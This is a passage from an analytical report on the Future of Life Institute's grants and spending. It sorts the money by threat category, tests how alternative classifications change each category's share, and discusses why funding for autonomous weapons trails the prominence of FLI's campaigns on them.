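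FLI's 2025 grants page describes general support for CARMA and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI but gives no amounts. Both would belong under loss of control, so "unknown" in the 2025 column does not mean zero.

The yearly columns show that FLI's interests shifted. Other subjects received three quarters of the categorized grant money in 2021–22 and about a tenth in 2024. The earlier share included $1 million each for the Foresight Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

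### Grants that could go in another row

The Center for AI Safety's award under the power concentration call was for more durable safeguards on open models, but many AI safety researchers would call this ordinary safety research. A $22,000 general grant to the same organisation, listed in FLI's 2023 annual report, is in the loss of control row.

The table omits the later award because its amount is unknown. Which category the award is counted under makes little difference. If it was $500,000, the most FLI expected to give, it would raise either power concentration to 17% or loss of control to 35%.

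How FAR AI's grant is classified makes a much larger difference. The research organisation received $1,858,000 in general support in 2023, the largest grant in the loss of control row. FLI describes FAR AI's mission as making AI "trustworthy and beneficial to society", which could mean stopping a model from deceiving its developers or stopping a criminal from misusing it. Because the grant is for general support, FAR AI can decide which work to spend it on. Counting the grant as work across threats would reduce loss of control's share from 33% to 24% and move it from first place to third.

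The $1.5 million grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in 2024 raises the same problem, since it was for the "risks and opportunities" of AI. Moving both grants out of the loss of control category would halve that category's share.

| Change to the sorting | Loss of control | Power concentration | Across threats | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 15% | 22% | 30% |
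| Center for AI Safety award ($500,000 assumed) under power concentration | 33% | 17% | 22% | 29% |
| The same award under loss of control | 35% | 14% | 22% | 29% |
| FAR AI moved to work across threats | 24% | 15% | 32% | 30% |
| FAR AI and the International Association both moved | 17% | 15% | 39% | 30% |
| Improve the News and Wise Ancestors added under other subjects | 23% | 10% | 15% | 53% |
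| Improve the News added under power concentration, Wise Ancestors under other | 23% | 38% | 15% | 24% |

The classification of Improve the News affects the totals most, because FLI gave it $8.3 million, more than the whole loss of control row. If a news site run by FLI's chair counts as a defence against control of information, power concentration could be FLI's best-funded threat. That classification seems generous, because the grant descriptions mention better "truth-finding tools" and a better "informational ecosystem", but not AI or who holds power.

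Autonomous weapons stay at zero under every version.

### Why the transfers have to come out

In 2022 FLI gave $187.6 million to the two related organisations it had just set up. Adding that to the $19.9 million of sorted grants would make "establishing related organisations" 90% of the total. The share for loss of control would fall to 3% and the share for power concentration to just over 1%, although the dollar amounts for both would stay the same.

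Kindora's profile puts FLI's "annual giving" at $207.1 million, but that figure is the sum of three years' grants and consists mostly of transfers of the endowment to new owners. A charity that relied on it when applying to FLI would be badly misled about its chances.

The table also leaves out $181 million in 2022 grants whose recipients are unknown. Most of that money probably went to the donor-advised fund, but if some went directly to outside groups, the table understates FLI's early giving, perhaps by a lot.

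### Where the growth in 2025 went

FLI's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The figures below come from its *Audited Financial Statements, December 31, 2024 and 2023* and *Financial Statements, December 31, 2025*.

| Spending ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of the 2025 increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.20 | 7.26 | 26.72 | 68% |
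| Marketing and communications | 0.96 | 1.86 | 5.79 | 14% |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.90 | 2.03 | 4.37 | 8% |
| Payroll | 2.59 | 3.56 | 5.02 | 5% |
| Travel and events | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.72 | 3% |
| Contracts and awards | 0.66 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 3% |
| Everything else | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 | slight fall |
| **Total** | **16.32** | **17.40** | **46.19** | |

FLI spent $17.6 million on its own programs in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024. Marketing spending tripled even before FLI launched Protect What's Human in February 2026. Payroll grew by only 41%, so most of the extra campaign spending went to outsiders rather than new staff.

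Grants nearly quadrupled to $26.7 million. FLI had paid almost all of this by the end of 2025, when it owed only $43,000 in unpaid grants, so the increase didn't come from recording several years of promised grants at once. It probably wasn't another transfer of the endowment either, because the auditors list FLI's dealings with related organisations and mention no grants to any of them.

Some of the growth may still come from a change in which account paid for the grants. The $8.6 million of grants in FLI's 2023 annual report seem to have come from the donor-advised fund. FLI's own accounts for that year include only about $2.7 million in grants, excluding the $6.5 million for Lightcone. If FLI paid for similar grants from its own account in 2025, its total giving grew by less than the increase in its accounts.

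Records account for less than half of the money FLI granted in 2025. The highest available estimate for the 13 power concentration awards is $5.6 million, and FLI offered up to $5 million for public engagement. Even if FLI paid both sums that year, about $16 million would remain. Fellowships, the second half of the Federation of American Scientists' award and the last payments for nuclear research might account for $2 million or $3 million of that. The rest, well over $10 million, presumably went to institutional grants.

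FLI's page for that year "highlights some" of these grants and describes eight. The only known amount is $487,000, for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Either several of the others were much larger, or FLI made many grants that the page leaves out. FLI's tax return for 2025 should settle this, since it has to list the US recipients.

The total for public engagement would probably rise most if the missing information were available. If FLI gave the full $5 million it offered under that call, and the other rows stayed the same, work across threats would be 38% of the sorted money, ahead of loss of control at 27%.

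### What FLI buys without making a grant

FLI's highest-paid contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, which received $1,452,708 for "compute security R&D". That was more than any sorted grant that year except the one to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The contract appears to be FLI's most direct spending on the secure chips that Aguirre's plan requires.

FLI's *2024 Grants* page adds that FLI joined a Survival and Flourishing Fund round on "Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees", devices that would let chips enforce agreed rules on their use. Tallinn largely finances the fund. The table excludes Mithril because it is a contract, and the hardware round because it has no stated amount. Including Mithril would raise the share for loss of control to 38%.

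Other contractors worked on FLI's campaigns. In 2024, Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, received $1.1 million, and Worldview Studio, a design company, received $425,750. FLI paid Dentons $439,130 for strategy and lobbying.

Lobbying itself made up only about 2% of FLI's spending in 2024. FLI reported $401,201 on its tax return, all for direct contact with officials or their staff. The total for 2021 to 2024 was $1.16 million, more than twice the amount in FLI's federal lobbying reports, probably because the tax definition covers more kinds of work and more governments.

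FLI's 2024 tax return divides its program costs into $8.9 million for grants and prizes, $3.9 million for education and outreach, and $3.0 million for policy, but does not sort any of this spending by threat.

### Fellowships and the donor-advised fund

The PhD and postdoctoral fellowships are the clearest example of loss of control funding missing from the table. FLI's 2022 annual report names eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, and FLI added three more PhD fellows and another postdoctoral fellow in 2023. At FLI's advertised rates, these 13 people would cost about $730,000 a year before tuition. Funding each PhD student for five years and each postdoctoral fellow for one would cost $2.9 million. Including that amount would raise loss of control's share to 42%, though some students joined partway through their degrees and will need less.

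The donor-advised fund leaves a bigger gap. Intellispect's copy of FLI's 2021 return and Kindora's list of Lightcone's grants show that FLI and Lightcone have together sent at least $30.8 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for work on their missions. The fund could have paid for about $13 million of the grants to outside groups in FLI's annual reports and nuclear awards. The other $17 million or so may still be invested, or may have gone to groups that FLI has not named.

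That fund could easily change the order of the other rows, but it would change the finding on weapons only if it were very different from FLI's other giving.

### The three threats compared

FLI's grants match its campaigns on **loss of control**, which comes first in the campaigns and, under the sorting used here, also gets the most grant money. Its share ranges from 17% to 42% under the changes tried above, so a reader can reasonably dispute its rank but not that FLI funds it seriously. The timing matched too, since FLI gave six safety research groups $4.6 million in 2023, the year of its letter asking for a pause.

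**Autonomous weapons are underfunded relative to their prominence in the campaigns.** Some money for work on weapons may be counted in other rows. The description of FLI's $170,000 grant for educating scriptwriters in 2022 used autonomous weapons as its example of irresponsible AI. The Elders, who received part of the 2024 grant that had five purposes, later cosponsored the New York forum on a weapons treaty.

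The largest possible match is the $665,111 that FLI gave in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024. Its tax return does not name the recipients of foreign grants. FLI's 2023 report says its staff "intensively advised and supported" Costa Rica in holding a regional conference on autonomous weapons, which produced a joint Latin American position in favour of a treaty. The report also mentions a conference planned for Sierra Leone, and FLI may have helped to pay for it. Small research grants seem less likely to explain the whole sum, because it would take more than 40 grants of $15,000, the amount FLI paid for designs of global institutions.

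Even on a deliberately high estimate, this changes little. The estimate assumes that the African grants were all for work on weapons, that the talks on military AI that FLI funded in 2025 cost $500,000, and that a quarter of the Federation of American Scientists' award also counts. The total is then $1.5 million, or 3% of all the outside grants in the table, including the untraced ones.

Counting staff work does not close the gap either. Two average employees for five years would add about $1.3 million. Including all $1.5 million of the miscellaneous fees FLI paid in 2021, when it released its second *Slaughterbots* film, would bring the total to $4.3 million. That is still under 5% of the roughly $93 million in outside grants and FLI's own costs over the five years, even though weapons were one of its best-known causes for much of that time.

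**FLI's grants have matched its concern about power concentration since 2025, though the size of the commitment is uncertain.** FLI asked for proposals within months of setting out this concern in its May 2024 position, and posted the awards a year later. There were no identifiable grants on the subject before then. Two grants from 2023, totaling $650,000, come close because they funded ways of finding out what the public wants from AI, a topic FLI later included in its call for proposals. The awards with published amounts make up 15% of the sorted money, and seven more have no published amount. This is a quick and fairly large commitment given how recently FLI began to stress the subject.

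### Why would grants and campaigns differ?

FLI could answer that grants and campaigns serve different purposes, so their shares shouldn't match. There is good evidence that it uses them together. In 2023 FLI's communications staff were placing articles and arranging interviews with Encode and The Elders, and in 2024 both received grants. Also in 2023, two years before it began funding public organising on a large scale, FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk from AI.

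This explanation could be used to excuse almost any pattern of grants. One test is whether FLI spends more of its own money where it makes fewer grants. It apparently does for autonomous weapons, since staff did most of the work, but the total is small even by the high estimate. Grants and campaigns may complement each other in work on superintelligence, but that would not make up for the lack of money for weapons.

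Alternatively, FLI may fund what other donors neglect. This fits its grants on power concentration, since one aim of the call was to find out who was working on the subject at all. But technical safety research still receives the most money in FLI's table, even though Open Philanthropy was already funding it in 2015.

A shortage of good applicants could also limit grants. FLI ran an open call on power concentration and found 13 projects worth funding. It has never run one on autonomous weapons, so it has not tested whether suitable projects exist. The groups in Stop Killer Robots already campaign on the subject, so a complete lack of good applicants seems unlikely.

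Issuing a call, reviewing applications and awarding grants takes about a year, which explains some of the pattern for power concentration. This delay cannot explain the pattern for weapons, because FLI has campaigned on them since 2015.

The best explanation is that FLI bases its spending on how much harm it expects and how soon, while its choice of campaigns also depends on where it can campaign cheaply. A letter or a speech at the United Nations costs little, so FLI can keep a cause in public view without paying for much work on it. Research on controlling AI costs millions of dollars a year, and advertising to voters costs more. This would explain why FLI gives little to work on weapons while its spending on AI in general has grown rapidly. The explanation would be wrong if the 2025 tax return listed several large grants for a weapons treaty.
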